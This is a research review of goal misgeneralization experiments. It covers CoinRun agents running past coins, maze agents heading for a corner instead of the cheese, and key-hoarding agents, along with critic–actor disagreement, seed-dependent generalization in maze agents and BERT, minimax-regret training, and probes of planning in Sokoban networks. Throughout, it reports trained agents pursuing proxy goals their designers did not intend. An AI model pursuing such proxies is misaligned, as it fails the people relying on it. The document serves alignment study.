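These theorems concern what an observer could infer from unlimited data. They don't show which of the goals that fit its training a real network will pursue. To find out, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on games adapted from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generates new levels automatically, so that an agent can't do well by memorizing a few of them. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained with PPO, usually on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels and watched what the agents did. One of these tests lets us directly compare a forecast based on values inside the network with one based on a description of its behavior.

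### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. Agents trained only on levels with the coin beside the wall at the right end usually ran past it when it was somewhere else. Putting the coin in a random place on 2 percent of training levels made this much rarer, and larger shares helped more. But 2 percent of the 100,000 training levels is 2,000, so the result doesn't show that a few examples would be enough.

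Agents sometimes touch the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end touched it more often than that, which suggests that seeing the coin had some effect on them. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Any influence of the coin on such an agent is probably small. Either a goal that gives the coin a little weight or a weak habit of moving toward coins would fit these results.

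Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, much like the maze network whose internals Turner and colleagues later studied. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the corner anyway. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training and enlarged the region in steps. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then often the wrong place to go. So a network can keep pursuing a proxy that sometimes fails during training. An observer who considered only goals that fit the training levels perfectly would have missed the one that best described this agent.

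In a third game, an agent picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still typically went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many it has collected. That looks like a habit of approaching anything shaped like a key, but the agent could also have a goal of collecting keys and a world model that doesn't distinguish a key from a picture of one.

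### Telling an agent from a device

Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization compares how well agents with goals and devices without them explain a path. They applied it only to paths they had scripted on a 20-by-20 grid. The script for goal misgeneralization took the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. The script for a capability failure moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the old route, which it then followed. The test distinguished these clear cases, but no trained network produced the paths, so they provide no evidence about what a network contains.

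The result also depends on which devices the test includes. *Agents and Devices*, the source of the method, describes a device by its inputs and outputs. In the grid, each device is a table that gives one action for each kind of cell ahead, such as an empty cell or a wall. Suppose a walker crosses a clear row from the left edge to the right. A quarter of the devices move right whenever the cell ahead is empty, so each of them accounts for every step. Of about 400 candidate goals, only the square at the end of the row makes every step the single best move. Both kinds of explanation allow for random mistakes in the same way, so the odds are 1/4 to 1/400, or 100 to 1, in favor of a device.

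If the walker has to find its way around walls, such simple devices soon fail and the agent explanation does better. CoinRun is in between. Its levels have obstacles, but a rule such as "run right, and jump when something is in the way" could handle many of them. If the set of devices included rules like this, the test might classify the CoinRun network as a device. Langosco and colleagues did not run the test on that network.

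### When the critic and the actor disagree

Langosco and colleagues tested what raises the critic's estimates of future reward in CoinRun by comparing those estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

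Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. In the episode they plot, the critic's estimate peaks around step 35, just before the agent reaches the wall. If the actor pursued what the critic valued most, it would stop at the wall or come back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which the description "moves right" predicted and the critic's values did not.

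As in the corridor, a 99 percent forecast would score 4.6 on the Kullback–Leibler measure if it were based on the critic and 0.01 if it were based on "moves right." But a goal fitted only to training behavior would not have justified 99 percent confidence. Moving right led to the wall on the training levels, so "moves right" and "goes to the wall" fit equally well. Watching the agent run past misplaced coins wouldn't have helped, because both descriptions predict that too. An observer who split the forecast evenly between them would score 0.69, much better than the critic-based forecast but no better than a coin toss. The 114 cases are also repeated runs of an agent, so they show how reliable its behavior was but not how many separately trained networks would behave this way.

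The critic may not count as an internal goal, because an internal goal has to help choose the network's actions, and a PPO actor doesn't use the critic's output when it acts. Deleting the critic's final layers after training wouldn't change how the agent plays. Defenders of the internal view can therefore say that the critic was the wrong place to look, and that the wall experiment doesn't count against internal goals. This is a fair reply, but the critic is the only part of these networks built to evaluate situations. Without it, a researcher has to find an evaluation somewhere in the actor, which may not contain one.

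There is also a case for taking the critic more seriously, because it helped to shape the actor. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. For a single step, the difference is

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is 0.999 in these experiments. If the critic's estimate rises from 6 to 8 when the agent jumps over a gap, the jump is worth about 2 more than expected, so training makes jumping there more likely. The critic's evaluation thus affects what the actor learns to do. But the actor can learn to jump without learning why the far side of the gap is better.

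The actor and the critic may have diverged because neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall. In training, the coin was always beside the wall, and touching the coin ended the level. Moving right near the end of a level had led to the coin, and the actor kept moving right beyond the wall. The critic had learned that a nearby wall means a reward is coming, and that cue was absent beyond the wall.

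A critic's estimate also predicts future reward, as well as ranking outcomes. With γ at 0.999, a coin 35 steps away is worth only about 3 percent less than one the agent is about to touch. The sharp rise near the wall therefore probably reflects reduced danger more than closeness to the coin. By then the agent has passed the enemies and gaps that could have killed it, so a high value may mean only that it is now unlikely to fail.

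The actor and critic in these agents shared most of their visual processing and had separate layers only at the end, so they disagreed even though they used the same features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the actor needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting returns.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an agent's actor and critic have separate features. In PPO agents that played Procgen games, separation made the actor's features 20 percent less informative about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's 35 percent more informative. The actor's features also became 96 percent less informative about whether one moment directly followed another, while the critic's became more than four times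 as informative.

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Its actor only has to sort what it sees into "accept" and "reject" to act perfectly. The critic has to estimate how many more parts the agent will judge correctly, so it needs information about what is still to come. A network that plans also needs to predict what will happen next, so an actor whose features carry little of this information is less likely to be planning. This is only weak evidence, because the measurements cover the features the actor receives and not everything it computes from them. Separating the actor and critic also increased the information about value in the actor's features by 37 percent. A probe could therefore find an estimate of value in the actor too, but researchers would still have to show that the actor uses it.

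### Examples without reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues looked for similar failures in systems that learn in other ways. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. When a new expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher generated the right number of questions. When it had no unknowns, Gopher generated redundant questions, such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

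Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's apparent goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. A simple rule about the form of the dialogue, "reply to a new expression with a question," fits its behavior just as well. Gopher behaved correctly with one and three unknowns, which rules out the even simpler rule of always asking two questions but doesn't show whether the model evaluated any outcomes.

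The flight-booking example is the only one in which anyone can read the system's goal directly. An assistant learns Alice's preferences from her past flight choices. It assigns weights to a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest weighted sum. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which predict every choice in its training data because Alice took expensive night flights only to avoid a stop.

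Suppose Alice can choose between two nonstop flights, a day flight that costs 4 units and a night flight that costs 9. The day flight scores −4 and the night flight −12 by her weights, but they score 4 and 11 by the assistant's, so the assistant books the night flight. Someone who read the assistant's weights could have predicted this, but an observer who knew only its past bookings could not have done so with confidence, because both sets of weights fit those bookings. The argument for looking inside holds here, but only because the designers built the assistant around a list of weights with known meanings. The example also shows how a fitted goal can go wrong, because the assistant got its weights by fitting them to Alice's behavior.

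In other examples, attributing a goal to the network adds little to the prediction. One image classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest describing its goal as detecting rulers, but we would predict the same behavior if we said it had learned to associate rulers with malignant lesions.

One of the reinforcement learning examples shows that a network's apparent goal can also lie between two candidates. In a grid game, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed most of the monsters, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. But it favored shields less than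 an agent that always preferred them would. A prediction based on either "wants shields" or "wants apples when it is safe" would therefore have been partly wrong.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce failures, so the examples provide little information about how common such failures are. They also acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which of the possible goals training will produce.

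### The same training, different results

Chance can decide which goal a network appears to pursue. Part of the evidence is another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The researchers concluded that it generalized by color more than by shape.

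Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this result. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear completely about half the time and gems about 20 percent of the time. If an agent had no preference between the two objects, went to whichever one it could see, and was equally likely to reach either when it saw both or neither, it would reach the gem 65 percent of the time. The observed 89 percent is still well above that, but the gap is smaller than it would be against an even split.

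Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which the objects were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Within each group, the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line through the same training procedure. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

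The explanation lies largely in how computers store color. Each image has red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mix of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line against a black background, but it can see a yellow gem. An apparent preference for shape or color may therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to rely on.

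To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. So one off-distribution test helped predict behavior in another, without the researchers looking inside the networks. The test revealed a difference in how the agents detected the target, which an observer fitting goals such as "reach yellow things" or "reach lines" might never have considered.

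The color channels don't explain all of the agents' preferences. When another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, only one channel contained any information about the line, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. Yet the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers do not know why. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, and a forecast based on the other 511 would have been wrong about it. The preference for color also doesn't carry over to every maze. Brown and Young studied more than 100 training pipelines and found that shape tended to matter more.

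An older experiment shows a similar split in language models and can be described without mentioning goals. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same BERT parameters and differed only in the starting values of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs like those in training, every copy was between 83.6 and 84.8 percent accurate, and two copies gave the same answer 93 percent of the time on average.

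McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model would say it does if it assumed that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. On examples like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. But when the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers," no copy was right more than 4 percent of the time about whether the senators helped the managers. Someone who had tested one copy could therefore have predicted how the others would do on passives, but not on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

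Later work found a sign of this difference in the copies' parameters. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* compares pairs of networks by moving in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other. If errors on familiar data rise sharply along the way, the two networks lie in separate basins, like valleys with a ridge between them. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 copies by basin gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by whether they relied on word overlap or syntax.

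A forecaster can use this method to predict a network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs from its parameters and familiar data, without finding a goal, but would still have to test at least one copy on the new sentences to learn which behavior each basin corresponds to. The method also works less well for some shortcuts. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports less distinct groups for models that assume a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it.

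### The comparison nobody made

These experiments confirm one premise of the argument for looking inside networks, that a network's behavior in training does not always determine its later behavior. The color study and the BERT study show this especially clearly, because their networks performed almost equally well on familiar tasks and then differed on new ones. But none of the experiments compares networks known to have internal goals with similar networks known to lack them. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. A CoinRun network could run past the coin whether it searches for routes to the end of the level, combines several context-dependent tendencies, or just runs right and jumps.

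Most of the goals in these studies are also descriptions of what the networks did, and researchers had not scored them as forecasts against alternatives. Langosco and colleagues considered it enough for their purposes to show that some plausible proxy fit the behavior, and they noted that others might fit too. The wall experiment went further by separating two such proxies. But nobody had identified an evaluation that the actor used, so even this test compared a description of behavior with the critic, not with an internal goal.

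For a direct comparison, researchers could train a second system, with no explicit weights, to make the same bookings as the flight-booking assistant. They could then ask forecasters to predict what both systems will do with new flights, showing some only past bookings and letting others also examine the systems' internals. If examining the internals improved predictions only for the assistant with explicit weights, the value of internal evidence would depend on there being a goal to find. If it improved predictions equally for both, knowing the mechanism would matter more than whether the mechanism contains a goal.

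### Training on levels where the goals differ

Developers may care more about preventing a failure than predicting it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how to prevent goal misgeneralization when training includes only a few "distinguishing levels", where the intended goal and a proxy require different behavior.

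Standard training aims for a high average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Training that may stop anywhere within ε of the best average may therefore stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. For example, if only 1 percent of levels have the cheese away from the corner, a policy that always goes to the corner can be within 0.01 of the best average. If 95 percent of later levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return by more than 0.5 on each, the same policy will average more than 0.475 below the best possible.

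The alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall on a level θ is the policy's regret,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum covers all policies π′. Training then minimizes the largest regret that the adversary can find. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. A policy that ignored the cheese would fail this requirement, because the adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner.

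This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions in three grid games. In two of them, cheese in a corner and keys and chests, standard training produced goal misgeneralization until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent it. The share needed therefore varies by game, since 2 percent largely solved the problem in CoinRun. With the cheese in a corner, every regret-based method tested succeeded when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing.

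The methods did less well when they had to estimate regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, from experience. Without a known solution, the adversary can only use the highest return the agent has achieved so far as its estimate of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely did well on distinguishing levels by chance, so this estimate was often too low, and one regret-based method did worse than standard training. When the researchers gave the same method the true maximum, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

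Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured only the agent's returns, so an agent that now goes to the cheese might have acquired an internal goal of reaching it, or better rules for finding it. Their approach also requires the reward to be correct on the rare levels that the adversary selects. When no training level was distinguishing, the approach worked only if the adversary could create such levels by editing others. This is a practical version of Demski's worry about choosing a set of changed environments, because the agent gets no training on changes that the adversary cannot make.

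## Whether policies without a known internal goal generalize systematically

Psychologists who study animals also have to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal or following a good rule, because a hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful either way. In their oldest test, outcome devaluation, they make the food unpleasant after the rat has learned to press the lever, then see whether it still presses. The test in which a network finds a coin when its battery is already full works the same way.

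### Making the reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. The lever produced sucrose pellets, and injections of lithium chloride made the rats ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. In the final test, when the lever delivered nothing, rats with an aversion to its food pressed it less than the control rats did.

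Both groups had learned to dislike a food about equally strongly, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. A rule such as "press when the lever is in front of you" does not use what they learned about the pellets.

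de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that an animal passes this test only if it knows what its action leads to and can evaluate that outcome in light of its current needs. This is close to the definition of an internal goal, and the evidence for it is entirely behavioral. The experimenters had to change the value of the outcome, though, and that is harder to do with many trained networks. A CoinRun network receives no reward after training and has no appetite to spoil. Researchers would need a network with an input such as a battery gauge, or would have to alter its internal evaluation directly.

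The test can also mislead. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sucrose solution in a single session. Right afterward, half the rats got an injection that made them ill. The others got the same injection six hours later, which did not put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no reward available, the rats injected right away did less of the second action than the others but as much of the first. In another experiment, rats reduced the first action only if they had tasted the sucrose again after becoming ill. Balleine and colleagues think the second action was sensitive to a learned reaction to cues close to the reward, while the first depended on the rat's experience of what sucrose was now worth. So a rat may keep acting because it has not yet learned that the reward is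 worth less to it, and may act less for reasons that have little to do with planning.

According to de Wit and colleagues, rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing the lever after extensive training. Psychologists call this continued pressing a habit. If the same thing happens in networks, more training on the same levels could replace a goal with a rule without visibly changing behavior on those levels.

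Researchers have had trouble finding this effect in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues later failed to produce habits through longer training in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students responded to signals by pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practiced 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing to avoid shocks to that wrist than students who had practiced twice.

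Some of the behavior that other researchers reported as habitual may have been goal-directed. For example, someone who keeps pressing to have a snack for later is pursuing a goal that the experimenter has failed to remove. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead of food, so that earning the devalued outcome meant losing money. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual behavior than one day, and about two thirds clearly adjusted to the change. Those who did not adjust tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant and were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Data from two earlier studies with food showed a similar relationship.

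Other work suggests that people do form habits but usually override them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people who had practiced one set of responses much more than another were biased toward it when they answered within about a second. The bias largely disappeared when they had two and a half to three seconds. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that longer training had no effect on a different test, in which the reward stops depending on the action. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* suggests that laboratory training is too short, too concentrated and too unlike daily life to form habits. A person can have a habit and a goal that favor different actions, and the time available helps determine which one they act on.

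### Consistent, predictable and directed

People might call behavior "systematic" because it has any of three properties. Behavior is consistent if choices in different situations fit a single pattern, predictable if someone could have forecast it beforehand, and directed if the agent finds new means to an outcome when the old ones fail. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes is not behaving at random, but its behavior has only some of these properties.

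An agent can be consistent without being predictable, for example if it has a stable ranking of fruit that nobody could have inferred from its training. Another agent might always pick apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. Anyone who knows this can predict each of those choices, even though no consistent ranking fits all three. Directed behavior comes closest to requiring an internal goal. Adams and Dickinson showed that their rats' lever pressing depended on the value of the food, but the rats did not have to find another way to get it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that their behavior was directed.

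### A stable ranking of objects

The maze agents that Brown and Young studied provide much more evidence about consistency and predictability. Each agent trained with PPO on images of randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and 96 went on to train on a second goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Further agents trained with a worthless second object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents.

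Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some objects had a color or shape that had never belonged to a goal. Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two such objects, so it could easily have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess federations do with players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that an agent chooses A over B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)). If a cross scores 200 points more than a plus sign, and the plus sign 200 more than a ring, the agent should choose the cross over the plus sign 76 percent of the time and over the ring 91 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties, the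 object that the agent chose more often had the higher score.

These scores are a fitted goal. Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of the 276 pairs, or 207 pairs, with 100 mazes each, which comes to about 20,700 off-distribution episodes per agent. The result shows that the agents were consistent, but not that anyone could have predicted their choices from training. It is also compatible with the kind of context-dependence that shard theory describes. Each pair's result is an average over 100 mazes, so an agent that goes to whichever object looks closer, with some bias toward crosses, could still produce a consistent ranking.

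The rankings reflected the agents' whole training history. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably.

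### Forecasting the ranking from training history

Brown and Young also built a forecasting method, called latent policy gradients, that uses only an agent's training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, the same as the total number of colors and shapes, and simulates how training would change them.

The method gives each object a value, v = φ · Sw. Here w contains the ten numbers, φ marks the object's color and shape, and S is a table of weights. S allows some features to matter more than others, and allows training on one feature to affect another. When an agent faces objects a and b, the method predicts that it will reach a first with probability

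e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)).

The 1 in the denominator represents the chance of reaching neither.

The simulation begins with all ten numbers equal and takes 100 steps for each stage of training. Each later stage starts with the numbers the previous one produced. Each step moves w in the direction that most increases p + τh(p), where p is the predicted probability of reaching the training goal and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Since h(p) is largest when p is one half, the τh(p) term keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain to reach its goal. With only the goal in the maze, w settles when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted value of τ is 0.698, so v is about 1.43 and p is about 81 percent.

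An outer loop compares the forecasts with the agents' choices, then adjusts S, τ and the starting value to improve the fit. All the agents share these settings, 57 in total.

A simplified version shows why early goals persist. Suppose every feature counts equally, all ten feature values start at zero, and training on one feature doesn't affect the others. After an agent trains on a red diamond, red and diamond each have a value of about 0.72, for a total of 1.43. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies half of the required 1.43. The simulation splits the missing 0.72 between the two features, so red rises to 1.07 and cross only to 0.36. Cross would have reached 0.72 if the agent had trained only on the red cross. Diamond stays at 0.72 because training on the red cross doesn't change it.

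Psychologists know this effect from animal conditioning. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later presented with the light. Brown and Young based their idea partly on Robert Rescorla's 1972 model of conditioning.

The table of weights, S, accounts for a less obvious result. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly favored diamonds. In the fitted table, cross counts for more than red, and red for more than diamond. If all ten numbers start at zero and mazes where the agent reaches neither object are left out, the method gives the first agent a 62 percent chance of choosing a blue cross over a red plus sign. It gives the second agent a 61 percent chance of choosing the red plus sign over a blue diamond.

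The table compares the method with simpler forecasts by Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). For the middle column, Brown and Young fitted the settings to three quarters of the training histories and tested them on the rest. For the last column, they fitted the settings to agents with one training stage and tested them on agents with two.

| Forecast | New training histories | Two stages, fitted on one |
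|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions are clearly worse when they use only an agent's latest goal, but knowing the order of its goals usually improves them little. When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the data, it identified the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs, or 79.03 percent when they left out the chance of reaching neither. The version that used only the last stage identified it in 77.28 and 71.69 percent, respectively. These figures come from the same data used for fitting, so they aren't directly comparable with the 89.73 percent for held-out pairs.

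Fitting scores separately to each agent's own choices lowers the average loss to 0.092. On the same data, the loss is 0.151 for latent policy gradients and 0.368 for an even split, so the training history accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement possible with a stable ranking. Latent policy gradients use 57 shared settings, compared with 7,152 separately fitted scores.

The forecaster still needs a good deal of off-distribution evidence, but it comes from other agents. Brown and Young could not have known that crosses would matter more than red things without watching some agents choose between them. Their method is therefore most useful to a developer who has already tested many similar agents and wants to predict how a new one will behave. They also trained only one agent per history. Since identically trained agents can choose differently between colors and shapes, some of the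 remaining error may be due to chance, which no forecast from training history could remove.

### What the ten numbers describe

One could call the ten numbers an agent's goals, because they assign values to outcomes and predict which outcomes the agent will bring about. In this report's terms, they are then a kind of fitted goal, though Brown and Young infer them from the agent's training and other agents' behavior.

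One could also roughly describe them as feature weights, meaning that the network has learned to approach red things with one strength and crosses with another, and the two add up. But an agent's attraction to a red cross is not simply its attraction to red plus its attraction to crosses, since the loss is 0.125 when each agent has its own value for each color and shape, compared with 0.092 when it has its own value for each object.

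It is safest to read the numbers as a summary of behavior. Brown and Young did not find them inside a network, and their forecasts would be just as accurate if no network contained anything like these numbers. To show that the numbers describe something inside one of these agents, researchers could look for activity that represents "cross", increase it by a measured amount, and check whether the agent's choices shift as the method predicts. Even if they did, the agent might be following a rule instead of evaluating outcomes, as with the altered record of a coin's position.

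The mazes do not separate these possibilities well, because the agents found their way around walls in new mazes only after training on thousands of mazes with the same kind of walls. The study shows that these agents were consistent and fairly predictable, but not whether they were directed. It also weakens the claim that a forecaster has to find an internal goal, since these forecasts did well without one. However, it can't show which approach predicts better, because nobody has given a rival forecaster the same agents and access to their internals.

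### Rules that carry over badly

A heuristic policy's behavior is easier to predict when the whole policy is readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train decision trees, which are series of if-then tests that end in a decision. In a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization, the agent turned out to be following a wall. Such behavior can be fully consistent, and anyone who has read the tree can predict it in a new layout by tracing where the wall leads, even if the wall no longer leads to the goal. As with Network C in the corridor, looking inside the policy helps predict its behavior even though there is no internal goal to find.

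Some networks perform very well using rules that are inconsistent with one another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The paths all followed Newton's laws, so a model that had learned those laws should have been able to apply them to a related task after a few examples. The researchers then gave the model a little more training, this time to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used.

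The researchers tested other networks on many small, invented tasks. In the board game Othello, for example, they could label every position 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few of the labels, and check its answers for other games. The network should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often give different answers for games that reach different positions. A network that always gives the same answer meets only the first requirement. The networks tended to rely on which moves were legal next rather than on the position itself.

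This is compatible with the earlier finding that an Othello network's internal map of the board affects its predictions, because a network can use such a map to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something else.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their networks behave as if they had learned heuristics specific to each task. The orbit model predicted paths accurately across solar systems, but its predictions of force were not consistent with any one law. Because an orbit model has no goal and this test required further training, the result provides little direct evidence about how a finished agent will act in a new maze. It does show that a network can succeed in many new cases without relying on a rule that works more widely.

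*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so before training the network treated neighboring bins as no more related than distant ones. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they could recover positions only roughly from its representations of the bins, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise positions. In a simpler task with a single coordinate, doubling the number of bins more than doubled the data needed to represent positions equally well.

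Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. Given a long record of past positions, the networks fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When the researchers limited them to the most recent positions, the networks developed representations of Newtonian forces instead.

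A network that fits one ellipse to a long record of a planet's positions and a network that works from only the last two positions can both predict an undisturbed orbit. If a passing star knocked the planet onto a new path, the first network would combine positions from before and after the change, while the second would predict correctly again after two positions on the new path. Someone who knew how much of the record each network could use might predict this difference without having found the rule inside either network.

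### Networks with a known plan

Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban provide a contrast, because researchers have found plans inside them. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the type of network that Guez and colleagues had trained without a built-in planner. They used probes to read off the network's planned route and the directions of its planned pushes. When they altered these internal plans, the network's moves changed to match. The network also solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move. This resembles the human experiments, in which people with more time to respond relied less on habit.

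Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar plans in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024). The network's design limited it to levels of 10 by 10 squares. They used what they had learned about its plans to modify it to accept larger levels, and the modified network solved difficult levels far outside its training. In a 2025 follow-up, they described how the network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network suppresses the path's last few steps so another route can replace it.

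This is better evidence of directed behavior than the maze agents provide, because it includes a mechanism for finding another route when one fails. But probes that show where the network plans to push a box do not show the goal behind that plan. The larger levels also had the same kinds of boxes and targets as the training levels, so they tested whether the planning still worked, but not whether the network would pursue the same outcome if, for example, the targets looked different or pushing a box onto one no longer helped to finish the level.

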